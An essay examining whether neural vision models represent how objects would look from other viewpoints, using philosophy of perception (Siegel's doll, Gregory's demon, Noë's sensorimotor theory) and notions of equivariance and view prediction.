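# Whether vision models represent how things would look from other viewpoints or only the current view

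## What it would mean for a visual state to concern other viewpoints

A photograph shows a scene from one viewpoint, meaning one position and one direction of looking. It leaves out the other sides of objects and how the objects would look from elsewhere. Artificial vision models are neural networks that recognise, describe or generate pictures, and they learn mostly from photographs and video. When such a network processes a picture of a mug, its internal state may concern only how the mug's visible surfaces lie relative to the camera, or it may also concern how the mug looks from the other side of the table, or what the camera would record if moved there. A network could do many ordinary tasks with pictures in any of these cases.

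The question comes from the study of human perception. Sensorimotor contingencies are the regular ways in which sensory input changes as the perceiver or the object moves. For example, when you step to the left, a nearby chair shifts to the right against the wall behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), one family of theories holds that perception requires an ability to anticipate such changes. The philosophers Alva Noë and Susanna Siegel place something like these anticipations within visual experience itself, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses predictions of this kind to explain why objects feel real. In *Visual Content, Expectations, and the Outside World*, Gregory compares a doll with a phosphene, such as the "stars" that follow a knock on the head. Only the doll looks to be out in the world. Gregory's explanation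 is that the doll's presence, unlike the phosphene's, has consequences for how things look from other places.

If a theory of this sort is right, having states that concern other views is one condition, perhaps among several, for experiencing objects as real, and a network whose states concern only the current view does not meet it. The question also matters in practice. Ding (2026) observes in *Beyond the Training Cameras* that an image generator that kept track of viewpoint could draw shadows and perspective consistently, and that people could steer it to a new camera position.

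### The models, their features and probes

An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that other programs can use. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that learned from images without captions or labels, and shows that a single unchanged copy can be used both to detect objects and to outline them. Other encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, learn from pictures paired with text.

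A video model does the same for moving pictures. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. They blanked out parts of each clip and had the network predict an internal description of the missing parts, not their pixels. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train an added predictor, which takes in the robot's next action and returns a description of the next frame. An image generator works in the opposite direction, producing a picture, typically from a text prompt. Some of the models Ding studied are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. A vision-language model joins an encoder to a language model so that people can ask it about a picture in words. Assran and colleagues built one on top of their video encoder.

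When one of these networks processes a picture, each successive layer produces many numbers, called activations or features. Researchers usually study these features in a frozen network, one whose training is over and whose weights, the settings it has learned, stay fixed. To find out whether the features contain information about some property, such as the camera angle, a researcher trains a probe, a small predictor that takes the features as input and outputs the property. A probe is often just a weighted sum. The researcher fits it on pictures whose camera angle is known and tests it on new ones. A probe can succeed for more than one reason, and Ding warns that a flexible enough probe can extract information that the network never uses, so careful studies add controls.

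### Content and its carrier

To say that an internal state has content is to treat it as being about something, in a way that can be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares this kind of content to the contents of a newspaper, meaning what its stories convey, rather than the contents of a bucket. Gregory defines the content of a visual state more precisely, as the set of conditions that determine whether the state is accurate.

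What a state represents, its content, is distinct from the state itself, which carries that content. On a map, the printed lines are the carrier and the terrain is the content, a comparison taken from the online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a network, the carrier may be a single unit or, more often, a direction in activation space. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both, and so confuse what a model represents with which part of it does the representing. This confusion matters here because a researcher may learn that camera angle has its own plane in the activations, and at which layer the plane appears, without learning whether the state concerns any view but the current one.

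*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts scientists' working answers to the question of what gives a carrier its content. On the loosest answer, a state represents whatever it depends on statistically, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. This answer cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet their visual states carry as much information about the stimulus as before. Stricter answers require that the information be in a format the rest of the system could use, which is usually tested with a linear probe, or that the system actually use it.

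The philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for activations to represent a property, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates for networks: the activations must correlate with the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepts the first two conditions, so he also requires more than correlation. But he treats the possibility of misrepresentation more as a standard that a theory of content has to meet than as a way to work out what a given content is.

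Correlation is an especially serious problem for viewpoints. If the scene is fixed, the camera's position determines how the scene would look from 30 degrees further round, so any activation that tracks the position also tracks that other view. Probes trained to output the current angle and the other view could both succeed using the same features. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. The brain's first visual area responds strongly to a natural scene on a computer screen, and on that evidence alone it might be a detector of scenes, edges or even images on computer screens. The classic remedy is to break the stimulus down until the candidate features no longer vary together. Something similar can be done with views of a mug.

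### Four readings of one mug

A camera faces a mug on a table from the mug's own height, and the handle is at the back, out of sight. Suppose the network has processed many mugs before, so that if its state concerns the far side at all, it represents a handle there.

On the current-view reading, the state is accurate if a curved, glazed surface of a certain height faces the camera at a certain distance. It would be inaccurate if the camera were facing a flat board with a mug painted on it. It would still be accurate if the mug were sawn in half from rim to base and the open side were turned away, because the state concerns only the surfaces facing the camera, and those are all in place.

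On the whole-shape reading, the state also represents the mug's far side. It is accurate only if the body closes up behind and a handle sticks out there, so it is inaccurate for the sawn mug. But the added content concerns only shape and involves no viewpoint other than the camera's.

On the other-viewpoints reading, the state concerns how things look now from places other than the camera's. One such place, p, is on the far side of the table. The state is accurate only if the mug's handle is in plain view from p, in front of the mug's body. This can be true even if nobody is at p. Gregory rejects the proposal that things look a certain way from p if anyone who stood there would experience them that way, because something might distort that person's eyesight. Requiring the experience to be accurate when it occurs doesn't help, because the person's arrival might change the scene. He holds instead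 that a way of looking belongs to p if it captures what things are actually like around p.

The other-viewpoints reading adds something to the whole-shape reading, because a mug's shape does not fully determine how the mug looks. If a small card stands upright beyond the handle, where the body of the mug hides it from the camera, the mug's shape is the same as before, but the card blocks the view of the handle from p. The other-viewpoints state is then inaccurate, even though the whole-shape state is still accurate.

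The expected-appearance reading involves the viewer, because the state is accurate only if the camera would record the handle if it moved to p. Gregory calls such content "counterfactually subjective", and he separates it from the rest with a story about an Evil Demon who would freeze a person's visual experience if that person changed position at all, but who never has occasion to act. The camera's equivalent is a fault that would make it repeat its last frame as soon as it moved. The handle is there, and things look from p just as they should, but the camera would never record it, so the expected-appearance state is inaccurate. The expected-appearance state can also be accurate when the state on the other reading is not. Suppose the sawn mug is back on the table and the camera has software that inserts a picture of a handle when it arrives at p. The camera would then record what was expected,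 although no handle can be seen from p or from anywhere else.

| Situation | Current-view | Whole-shape | Other-viewpoints | Expected-appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mug, handle at the back | accurate | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Front half of a mug, nothing behind it | accurate | inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
| Whole mug, hidden card beyond the handle | accurate | accurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
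| Whole mug, camera that would freeze on moving | accurate | accurate | accurate | inaccurate |

These verdicts depend on the contents being specific, but a state could concern other viewpoints more loosely. Gregory's proposal for human vision is only that things look different from some suitably placed viewpoints, and a card behind the handle is compatible with that.

### Invariance, equivariance and view prediction

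Researchers who work on networks seldom put the matter in terms of accuracy. They ask how a network's features behave when the viewpoint changes, and for this they have exact notions. Let s be a scene and v a viewpoint, and write

x_v = render(s, v)

for the picture that the scene yields from there. An encoder f turns the picture into features f(x_v). A movement g, such as a walk of 30 degrees round the table, takes the camera from v to gv.

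The features are invariant if they stay the same from one viewpoint v to another, v′:

f(x_v) = f(x_v′)

They are equivariant if they change by a fixed rule:

f(x_gv) = R(g) f(x_v)

Here R(g) is usually a matrix. It depends on the movement g, but not on the scene or where the camera started. *EquiVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, and *seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) both note that invariance is the special case in which R(g) leaves the features unchanged. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) adds that these transformations should combine as movements do, so that R(g)R(h) = R(gh). Otherwise, two half-turns about the same axis might not return the features to their original values.

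View prediction is a matter of what someone can compute from the features. There is a function P which takes the features and a movement d and returns the picture from the new place:

P(f(x_v), d) = render(s, v + d)

Often the function returns the features of the new picture instead of the picture itself. Ghaemi and colleagues train their network this way, on short sequences of views paired with the movement from each to the next.

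A small example shows equivariance at work. Let a be the angle from which the camera views the table, and suppose that the encoder stores it as the pair (cos a, sin a). At 20 degrees the code is (0.940, 0.342). The rule for a further 30 degrees is the ordinary rotation matrix, with cos 30° = 0.866 and sin 30° = 0.5:

new first number = 0.866 × 0.940 − 0.5 × 0.342 = 0.643

new second number = 0.5 × 0.940 + 0.866 × 0.342 = 0.766

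This is (cos 50°, sin 50°), exactly what the encoder would produce from a picture taken at 50°. The same matrix works from any starting angle, and applying it twelve times returns the original code. Codes much like this one occur in real networks. Ding found a plane in eight frozen models in which the difference between two objects' features traces (cos a, sin a) as the camera circles them.

The example also shows that equivariance does little to settle whether a state concerns other viewpoints. The code satisfies the equation perfectly, but it consists of two numbers that have nothing to do with handles. It is most naturally interpreted as representing where the camera is now, which fits the current-view reading. A richer code would not change this by satisfying the same equation, because the equation relates the network's states on two occasions. Similarly, we can work out where a clock's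 hand will be at one o'clock from its position at noon and the rule for its motion, but the hand at noon still indicates only noon.

Hidden parts raise a further difficulty. Suppose that two mugs, one with a handle at the back and one with no handle, give the same picture from v, so that the encoder produces the same features for both. R(g) turns equal features into equal features. If the equation holds for both mugs, the encoder must therefore also give them equal features from gv, where only one picture shows a handle. An encoder that was equivariant over every possible scene would have to ignore whatever a scene can hide. It need not ignore as much if the range of scenes is restricted, for instance if all mugs have handles. Cohen and Welling argue that because a movement in space can bring entirely new structures into the picture, no rule defined on pictures alone will mirror such movements.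 Their remedy is for the model to infer the scene behind the picture using prior knowledge about scenes. Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations*, likewise find no rule available in advance for how a picture changes when an object turns out of the picture plane. The inferred scene that Cohen and Welling propose is most simply a whole-shape content. How the scene looks from other viewpoints would follow from that content, given the lighting and the surroundings, but need not be part of it.

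Views that look alike cause a milder failure. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) describes a method that learned a code for pictures of a turning bookshelf without being told the angles. Where the bookshelf looked the same at two different angles, the method mapped both pictures to the same point, which broke the circle that the code should have traced. A plain mug would cause the same problem over the whole range of angles that hide its handle, unless something else on the table revealed the camera's position.

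Researchers measure these properties by degree. Ghaemi and colleagues train a regressor to recover the rotation between two views of an object from the views' frozen features, and use its score as a measure of equivariance. SimCLR, an encoder whose training favours invariance, scored 0.35 and their own model scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This test is looser than the equation, because a regressor can recover the rotation even if the features don't change by the same rule in every scene.

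Invariance is even less informative about the readings. An encoder would be invariant if it returned the same number for every picture, or only the word "mug". A full description of the mug's shape in terms of its own axes would be invariant too, and would support the whole-shape reading. A complete list of how the mug looks from every direction is also the same wherever the camera is, so invariance does not rule out representing looks from other viewpoints.

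View prediction seems to come closest, since its output is another view, but much depends on whether the function P is part of the network. If a researcher trains P afterwards on frozen features, the knowledge of what mugs look like from behind may be entirely in P. Even if f only passed on the raw pixels, a powerful enough P could draw a plausible handle, and that would not show that the pixels represent the handle. The case is stronger when the network runs P as part of its own task, because it then uses the information about the other view. Even then, the state may hold only a shape, from which P computes a view once the movement is specified. P's output would also be the same whether it represented how things now look from v + d or what the camera would record on getting there.

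## Arguments from what seeing is like

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the subject's own point of view. He held that someone who looks at a table genuinely sees only one side of it, yet perceives the whole table. In a passage that Gregory quotes, Husserl says that the table has other sides and that further perceptions would bring them into genuine view. The first claim fits the whole-shape reading, but the second sounds more like the expected-appearance reading, because it concerns what the perceiver would go on to see. Much of the later argument is about whether such expectations are part of the content of seeing a table or only accompany it.

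In his 2004 book, as quoted by Gregory, Alva Noë says a tomato looks bulky, even though its back is out of sight, because the viewer implicitly understands how its appearance depends on movement. For Noë, to experience a figure as a cube is likewise "to understand how its look changes as you move". This understanding is practical, which leaves open whether it needs an internal description of these sensorimotor contingencies.

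These passages conflate a causal claim with a claim about content. The causal claim is that people's grasp of the effects of movement helps to make their experience what it is. The claim about content is that the experience is accurate only if the tomato's look would change in the right ways. Noë often seems to want the claim about content, as when he writes that a fire engine that looks red looks as though its appearance would vary in ways we can follow. But Gregory complains that Noë's most forceful arguments support only the causal claim, a limitation that the philosopher Ned Block had noted in 2005.

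Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, says that sensorimotor knowledge partly constitutes the ability to perceive and doesn't merely cause it, the way training improves a boxer's punch without being part of it. This is still not a claim about content, because something can be part of an ability without representing anything. A cyclist's sense of balance, for example, is part of riding a bicycle but is not a statement about bicycles that could be true or false.

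Some of Noë's own evidence illustrates the complaint. He reports that when people put on goggles that swap left and right, their vision at first partly breaks down, rather than things simply looking swapped. It recovers as they explore their surroundings and master the new effects of movement. Even if he is right, and nobody could see normally without such mastery, the adapted wearers, as he describes them, see that objects on the left are on the left, which is a fact about where things are and not about movement.

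His reply to Block's separate charge that the theory is a form of behaviourism leaves the same gap. When someone shouts "Nein!", a listener who knows German hears a refusal, while one who knows only English may hear the number nine. Knowledge of German shapes the first listener's experience, but the refusal that listener hears is not about the German language.

In *Visual Expectations and Visual Imagination*, Gregory (2017) nonetheless gives his opponents a good reason to appeal to the content of visual experience. You expect a teacup to look slightly different if you move your head, and also if you heat it with a blowtorch. You had to learn what blowtorches do, but the expectation about moving your head seems hardly to go beyond the way the cup looks now, and a small child would presumably share it. People show that they have such expectations when they are surprised, as anyone would be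 in Gregory's imagined case of a matchbox that seems to turn into a toy car as you move. If the way something looks gives rise to an expectation this directly, perhaps the content of the experience already includes it.

### Siegel's doll

In *Subject and Object in the Contents of Visual Experience*, Susanna Siegel (2006) argues that an ordinary experience of a fish or a table differs from a mere sensation, such as seeing stars, in that it presents its object as both independent of the perceiver and perceptually connected to them. Her main argument, as Gregory reports it, compares two encounters with a tiny doll.

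In the Good case the encounter is ordinary. You look at the doll, move about, and your experience changes as you expected. Later you return and something goes wrong. The doll looks exactly as before, but now nothing you do makes any difference to its look. You close your eyes or turn them to the left, and the doll is still there in front of you. After enough of this you stop expecting anything else, and an experience from that late stage is the Odd case. The argument then runs:

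1. In the Good case you expect that if you suitably change your viewpoint on the doll, your visual experience will change as a result. In the Odd case you have lost this expectation.
2. The two experiences differ in what it is like to have them.
3. This difference is a difference in content.
4. The simple contents of the two experiences are the same. The doll looks to have the same colour, shape and texture, and in both cases it seems to be in front of you.
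5. The best explanation of the difference is that the conditional you expect to hold (if you suitably change your viewpoint, your experience will change) is part of the content of the Good experience and not of the Odd one.

The Good experience is typical, so Siegel concludes that conditionals of this kind belong to the content of ordinary seeing. She does not insist on the exact wording, since perhaps no sentence captures such a content precisely. The conditional is also deliberately weak, because it specifies only that your experience would change, not how. Noë's cube example requires far more specific information about how the look would change, so an objection that defeats Siegel's version defeats his too.

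In the claim about expectations, Gregory replaces Siegel's "substantial" changes of viewpoint with "suitable" ones. The reason is an imaginary case in which a perfectly uniform sphere, lit from within, sits in a dark room. Walking round to the opposite side is a substantial change, but nobody would expect the sphere to look different from there. They would expect it to look different from much further away. With the new wording, the claim seems safe for the Good case and is a reasonable guess about how people would adapt in the Odd one.

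It is less obvious that the experiences would differ. Losing an expectation does not always change how something looks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to people who have measured them. Siegel supports her verdict by pointing to phosphenes, which nobody expects to change with a change of viewpoint and which plainly do not look like things in the outside world. But a phosphene also lacks a face, hair and a dress, so the expectation is not the only difference between the two cases. The case would also be hard to test. The nearest real equivalent is an image that moves with the eye to stay fixed on the retina, and Noë mentions that such images soon fade from view. Still, Gregory finds the difference plausible and describes how it might come about. At first you would think you were seeing a real doll that was behaving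 very strangely, or hallucinating one. Its presence would stop seeming to have any bearing on the outside world only after the odd behavior had repeatedly been confined to this one item.

Gregory also accepts that the difference lies in content, since one doll looks external and the other does not. A critic could reply that it lies in the attitude instead. Remembering a red door may feel different from imagining one, even when the door has the same colour and shape in both cases, and this difference seems to come from the attitude rather than from what the door is like. Perhaps the Odd experience has similarly shifted from something like seeing towards something like imagining. Siegel would then need a further argument that such a shift must change the content.

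The weakest premise seems to be that the two experiences have the same simple contents. Siegel's reason for it is that the Odd doll seems to be in front of you, with the same face and hair. But a thing that stays in front of you whichever way you turn has no settled place in the room, and Gregory remarks of a similar case that spatial words may no longer apply comfortably by its later stages. If the Good doll looks to be on the shelf by the door and the Odd doll doesn't look to be at any such place, the experiences differ in a simple respect. The current-view reading could then explain the contrast by itself, because the Good experience concerns a surface at a certain distance in the room and the Odd experience no longer concerns any surface there. Siegel considers the idea that the Odd doll appears in a "mental space" of its own, and Gregory thinks she refutes it. Denying that the doll looks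 to be anywhere in the room is a more modest proposal, because it requires no second space.

The remaining step is the inference to the best explanation. The two cases differ in more than the expectation about your own movement. You also expect to be able to pick up the Good doll, and presumably not the Odd one. If every lost expectation marked a lost piece of visual content, the ordinary look of a doll would include what it would be like to hold it. Some philosophers might welcome that result, but the doll example does not establish it.

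### The demon who never acts

Gregory objects mainly to the conclusion, using the example of the distant Evil Demon who would have frozen your visual experience if you had changed your viewpoint. In this example, you sat still and looked at the room for a few moments, so the demon did nothing.

While you sat there, your experience would not have changed if you had moved. If Siegel is right, your experience represented that it would have, so it was inaccurate throughout, although every chair and book was exactly where it looked to be. Gregory finds this very counterintuitive. It is more natural to say that your experience was accurate if and only if the visible parts of the world were positioned the right way relative to your viewpoint, and that a remote and inactive demon is irrelevant to its accuracy.

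Siegel designed her argument so that it would not rest on intuitions about accuracy. She starts from a contrast between experiences and looks for what would explain it, a method that *The Contents of Visual Experience* presents as a general way of discovering the contents of experience. A defender could therefore say that Gregory's intuition is the kind of evidence the method was meant to improve on. This defence is limited, because everyone in the dispute takes content to be a matter of when an experience is accurate. If an explanation implies that experiences are inaccurate when nothing seems amiss, that counts against the explanation, even if it does not refute it.

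Siegel might do better to hedge the conditional by saying that if you changed your viewpoint, and nothing interfered with your sight, your experience would change. The demon interferes, so the hedged conditional stays true and your experience stays accurate. But it is hard to define interference without saying something like "whatever stops you from seeing things as they look from the new viewpoint". The hedge then presupposes the notion of how things look from a viewpoint you do not occupy, and Gregory builds his own account on that notion.

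### How things look from an unoccupied viewpoint

Let p be a viewpoint and let T be a type of visual experience, for example the type that covers every actual or possible experience indistinguishable from the one you are having now. When is T a way that things look from p? As with the mug, it is not enough to ask what a visitor to p would experience, even if the experience has to be accurate, because the visit might change the scene. Imagine a dark cellar with a lamp that switches on when somebody enters. A visitor would have an accurate experience of a bright cellar. Nobody is there now, however, and from inside the cellar things now look dark. Gregory's repair is to compare the visitor's experience with the surroundings as they actually are:

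*T is a way things look from p just in case, if someone occupied p and had an experience of type T, things would look to that person to be as they actually are around p.*

The experience of a bright cellar no longer qualifies, because the cellar is actually dark. And once the comparison is with the actual surroundings, the visitor has no work left to do. Everyone who has an experience of type T has things look to them to be a certain way. Gregory calls this the appearance-content of T, and it can be written C(T). His final principle is then

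*T is a way things look from p if and only if C(T) is true relative to p.*

The mug's handle is at the back as seen from the camera. T is the type of experience in which a handle stands out in front of a curved surface. C(T) is false relative to the camera's viewpoint and true relative to one across the table.

Gregory credits Neil Mehta with a hard case for this principle. The walls of a room are white, but trick lighting would make them look red to anyone who stood in the centre. The principle seems to imply that the room looks white from the centre, since white is the walls' actual colour, and this is surely wrong. Gregory is inclined to answer that the reddish experience does capture what things are like around the centre, and that the illusion lies in how people interpret it. He says that the case needs a longer discussion. A drawback of his answer is that the experience must represent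 less about the walls than it seems to, perhaps only how they appear in the light that falls on them.

Gregory uses this principle to offer another explanation of the doll. The Good doll looks to be in a space that contains your own viewpoint and many others, so you expect that things look different now from some of those other viewpoints. He proposes that this is part of the content of the Good experience and is missing from the Odd one. Because the content concerns how things look now, rather than any experience you would have later, the demon case is not an objection to it. While you sat still, the layout of the room settled how things looked from the other viewpoints, and nothing the demon might have done to your eyes could change that. Gregory suggests that the same is true of hearing. The sound of a stamped foot seems to have consequences for how things sound from elsewhere in the room,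 while the ringing of tinnitus does not.

A variation on the Odd case favours Gregory's account. In it, a doll comes closer or moves away every time you move your eyes. Your experience changes when you look elsewhere, so the conditional about changing your viewpoint holds. Yet Gregory thinks it fairly plausible that this doll too would come to seem like a phosphene. Siegel can handle the case, because she also holds that ordinary experience presents objects as not moving in response to the viewer's own changes of viewpoint. Gregory needs only one condition, since neither doll would seem to make a difference to how things look from anywhere else.

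He must still explain why we expect our own experience to change. He argues that we expect this because we expect the doll to look different from the side and take it for granted that, if we went there, we would register the stable and visible features of our surroundings. This expectation is elementary because it is so close to the content of the experience, but it is not part of that content.

Gregory leaves open whether, in going from the Good case to the Odd one, losing the expectations changes the content of the experience or a change in the content removes the expectations. Siegel seems to favour the first view. That view might explain the change, but it would still need an account of how losing an expectation removes a piece of visual content. Perhaps the expectation was literally part of the earlier experience. Gregory points out that Siegel faces the same question, so it does not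 count in favour of either of them.

The step from the doll to the other-viewpoints reading has a more serious gap. Gregory reasons, correctly, that an external doll has consequences for how things look from elsewhere, but an experience need not include everything that follows from its content. If you see three apples in a bowl, it follows that the number of apples is prime, yet nobody thinks that vision concerns primes. Gregory's defence is that content about other viewpoints registers the doll's place in a shared space using fundamentally visual materials. This makes it a natural way for vision to register that place, but not the only way, because an experience could simply locate the doll's surfaces in the room, with or without a far side. The doll example can't be used to decide between these proposals, because by the end of the Odd sequence the doll has lost its place in the room, its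 back, and its looks from elsewhere, all together.

### Turning the object instead of moving the viewer

Siegel and Noë both emphasise what happens when the perceiver moves. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field*, presses an objection he first made in 2011. You expect to see the back of an apple if you walk round it, but also if a passer-by knocks the apple and it rolls over. He calls expectations about the perceiver's movement agent-active and expectations about the object's movement object-active. Whenever your moving would reveal an unseen side, some movement of the object would reveal it too. So if agent-active expectations can explain why the apple looks solid, object-active ones can too. Someone watching buses and pedestrians from a café probably relies more on object-active expectations than on thoughts of getting up and walking round a bus.

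Noë partly concedes the point in one statement about the cube, where he adds in parentheses that its appearance would also change if it moved relative to him. But if expectations about the cube's movement were enough, expectations about one's own body would be unnecessary. This is a problem for Noë, who wants to conclude that the character of visual experience depends on having a body that moves. Cavedon-Taylor does not consider the objection decisive, but he says sensorimotor theorists have not yet answered it successfully.

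You also expect the Good doll to look different if somebody spins it round, and by the end of the Odd sequence you don't expect this. The contrast therefore gives no special support to a conditional about changes in your own viewpoint. An expectation about the doll being turned concerns how it would look from here, not from anywhere else. Both kinds of expectation involve the doll's shape. If you turn a mug 30 degrees on its axis, its outline changes just as it would if you walked 30 degrees round it in the opposite direction, although the background and the lighting behave differently. A single representation of the mug's shape could produce both expectations, which is some reason to prefer the whole-shape reading.

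Pictures raise a different problem for Noë. In Michelangelo's *The Deluge*, an example Cavedon-Taylor takes from Mikael Pettersson, a crowd climbs a hill. Only the few people at the front are visible, but the viewer senses many more behind them. Nobody expects to see the others by moving around in front of the painting. A sensorimotor theorist might reply that viewers imagine themselves inside the scene and then imagine moving around in it. Cavedon-Taylor finds this more complicated than the experience it is supposed to explain. He thinks it more plausible that mental imagery fills in the unseen people, as the philosopher Bence Nanay holds it does for the unseen parts of ordinary objects.

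The painting is a weaker objection to a view like Gregory's. The people at the back would be in plain view from some places on the painted hillside, and an experience could concern how the scene looks from those places even though no gallery visitor can reach them. A network that has learned only from photographs is in a position similar to the visitor's, since nothing it does changes which parts of a photographed scene are visible. If it has states that concern other viewpoints, it cannot have acquired them by moving and watching what happened.

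Cavedon-Taylor still uses agent-active expectations to explain one thing. The world does not look as though it stops at the edges of the visual field, and he attributes this to our expectation that we would see more if we moved our eyes or heads. He argues that expectations about objects cannot explain it. When a bird appears at the edge of your view, as far as you can tell from the experience alone, it might have come into existence there, so its arrival is at most a sign of a world beyond. An apple that turns over, by contrast, shows you its far side directly. If he is right, the case for expected-appearance content is stronger for the parts of a scene outside the visual field than for the backs of objects within it.

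### Whether vision starts from flat appearances

Noë's account relies heavily on expectations, partly because he thinks seeing begins with an object's perspectival shape. When you look at a tilted plate, you see its perspectival shape, an ellipse, and understand how that shape would vary as you moved. On his account, the two together amount to seeing that the plate is round. Briscoe (2008), in *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive*, objects that this "two-step" process closely resembles the sense-datum theory, an older view on which people directly see coloured expanses and only indirectly see tables and coins. He says both views hold that an object's apparent shape is its flat perspectival shape, and that whenever something appears elliptical, the perceiver sees something that really is elliptical.

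Noë answers part of this by saying that looks are relations among an object, the position of the perceiver's body and the light, whereas sense-data were usually thought to be mental items. Kim (2024), in *Naïve realism and sensorimotor theory*, quotes this reply but doubts that it fully removes the worry that appearances stand between perceivers and things. The reply does not answer Briscoe, who objects to the claim that appearances are flat. In his view, we are first conscious of surfaces laid out in depth, which the visual system recovers from cues such as shading, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. Whether a tilted coin looks elliptical at all is partly an empirical question.

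If vision supplied only flat outlines, expectations about other views would be a natural way to explain how we see solid things. But if vision supplies surfaces in depth from the start, the roundness of the plate is already part of the current view, and such expectations are needed at most to account for the unseen sides.

Briscoe argues that Noë confuses two abilities: seeing how an object's visible surfaces lie in depth, and identifying its solid shape from any of the many directions in which it might appear. People can see the shape of an unfamiliar rock, and some patients with brain damage lose the ability to recognise objects but keep normal depth perception. Noë's account seems to Briscoe to be a theory of recognition. It resembles the "aspect graph", a network with a node for each distinct flat view of an object and links between neighbouring views. Such a graph records other views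 explicitly, and it can become very large. Jan Koenderink, who devised the idea with Andrea van Doorn, counted one view for a globe, 26 for a cube and more than 100,000 for a sculpture by Giambologna. Briscoe reports that experiments have not found evidence of such structures in human object recognition.

Briscoe also charges Noë with demanding too much knowledge of perceivers. Noë replies that sensorimotor knowledge is practical rather than a form of judgement or belief, and that animals without language have it too. Briscoe says this misses his complaint, which is that perceivers do not need the knowledge, not that it is too conceptual. He cites an observation by the vision scientist Mark Wexler. When you step to the left, the image of a solid object shifts to the right on your retina and also deforms, and in general you can predict how it will deform only if you already know the object's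 three-dimensional shape. To anticipate that the doll's nose will hide part of its far cheek, you need some idea of how far the nose sticks out. On this argument, the expectations depend on a prior grasp of shape, so seeing the shape can hardly consist in having them.

### Anticipation joined to acquaintance

Kim tries to keep Noë's anticipations but gives them a smaller role. He combines them with naive realism, the view that when you perceive something you are directly acquainted with it, so that the thing itself is a constituent of your experience. For Noë, even the side of an apple that faces you is present only as something you have access to. Kim objects that this leaves perceivers without an anchor in the world. A look is also too general to pick out one thing, because a real apple and an apple façade can look the same from where you stand. On Kim's view, you are acquainted with the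 side of the apple that faces you, and you anticipate how the other sides would come into view if you or the apple moved.

To show what the anticipations contribute, Kim describes a picture of an apple that looks real until you move and find that it is flat. When you go back to where you were standing, it no longer looks solid, although you are acquainted with the same facing surface. According to Kim, this is because you have stopped anticipating what you would anticipate of a real apple. The example is more familiar than Siegel's doll, since most people have at some time mistaken a picture or a shop-window dummy for the real thing. But a change in whole-shape content would explain it just as well. The thing looked at first as if it had a back and later didn't, and the anticipations may have changed only because of that.

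Kim's other objection is that Noë says too little about what happens when our anticipations are met or contradicted. Kim draws on Husserl, who described the facing side of a thing as "fully" given and the unseen sides as "emptily" given. As you walk round the apple, the unseen sides gradually become fully given. If the apple turns out to be half-eaten, what you see of its far side conflicts with what you anticipated, and you feel surprised or disappointed.

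Kim's proposal does not fit neatly among the readings, because he denies that acquaintance is a state with accuracy conditions and models anticipation on practical skill. But an anticipation can fail, as when an apple turns out to be half-eaten, so it has something very like success conditions, and these concern what the perceiver would encounter on moving. Kim's account could therefore handle the demon case. Your anticipations would have gone unfulfilled if you had moved, but you stayed where you were, in contact with the facing sides of the things around you, and Kim need not say that you saw any of them wrongly.

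## Theories on which perception predicts the results of possible movements

Noë had developed his idea of practical mastery earlier, with the psychologist Kevin O'Regan. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that a creature sees when it has mastered the sensorimotor contingencies of vision and is using that mastery.

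Some of these contingencies come from the eye, such as the retinal image going blank when the eyes close and expanding as you walk forward. Others come from the object. You can turn a pitcher so that its handle disappears behind the body and comes back, which you cannot do with a bottle, and knowing this is part of seeing a pitcher. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with all the distortions it would undergo if it moved relative to us, or we moved relative to it, so their definition already covers Cavedon-Taylor's example of an apple that rolls over by itself.

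A contingency between movement and sensation could reveal a shape without an inner picture of it. For example, when the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors. This would be true even if the optic nerve scrambled every signal, so a brain could detect straightness from what stays the same when it moves the eye.

To explain mastery, O'Regan and Noë describe a missile chasing an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the plane's image shifts right in its sights, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system is tuned to these regularities. In a broken one, the camera still registers the plane, but the system no longer uses that input properly.

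### Bodily skill or internal model

The missile example does not settle what mastery is. O'Regan and Noë deny that activity in an inner representation produces the experience of seeing, but they also write that the brain abstracts laws from the ways a shape distorts and that these laws code the shape. Silverman (2017), in *Bodily skill and internal representation in sensorimotor perception*, distinguishes two interpretations, on which mastery is either just a bodily ability or an internal representation of the contingencies, which the perceiver uses in perceiving.

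These theories imply something about the content of perception only if they are interpreted as describing an internal representation. If something in the brain represents that a handle will come into view when the pitcher turns, that representation is inaccurate when the handle has broken off. A bodily ability, like a cyclist's sense of balance, has no content that could be inaccurate in this way.

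Silverman favours the bodily ability, which he defines as being able to act in a way that is sensitive to the contingencies that currently apply. The hidden side of Noë's tomato is a difficulty for him, because someone who only looks at a tomato does nothing that shows sensitivity to its back. He answers by returning to the missile example. A guided missile flies straight when the plane is in the centre of its sights, and so would a missile built to hold its course whatever its sensors registered. But only the guided missile is exercising a sensitivity to what would happen if it turned. He suggests that a person who sits and looks is likewise making implicit use of everything they have mastered.

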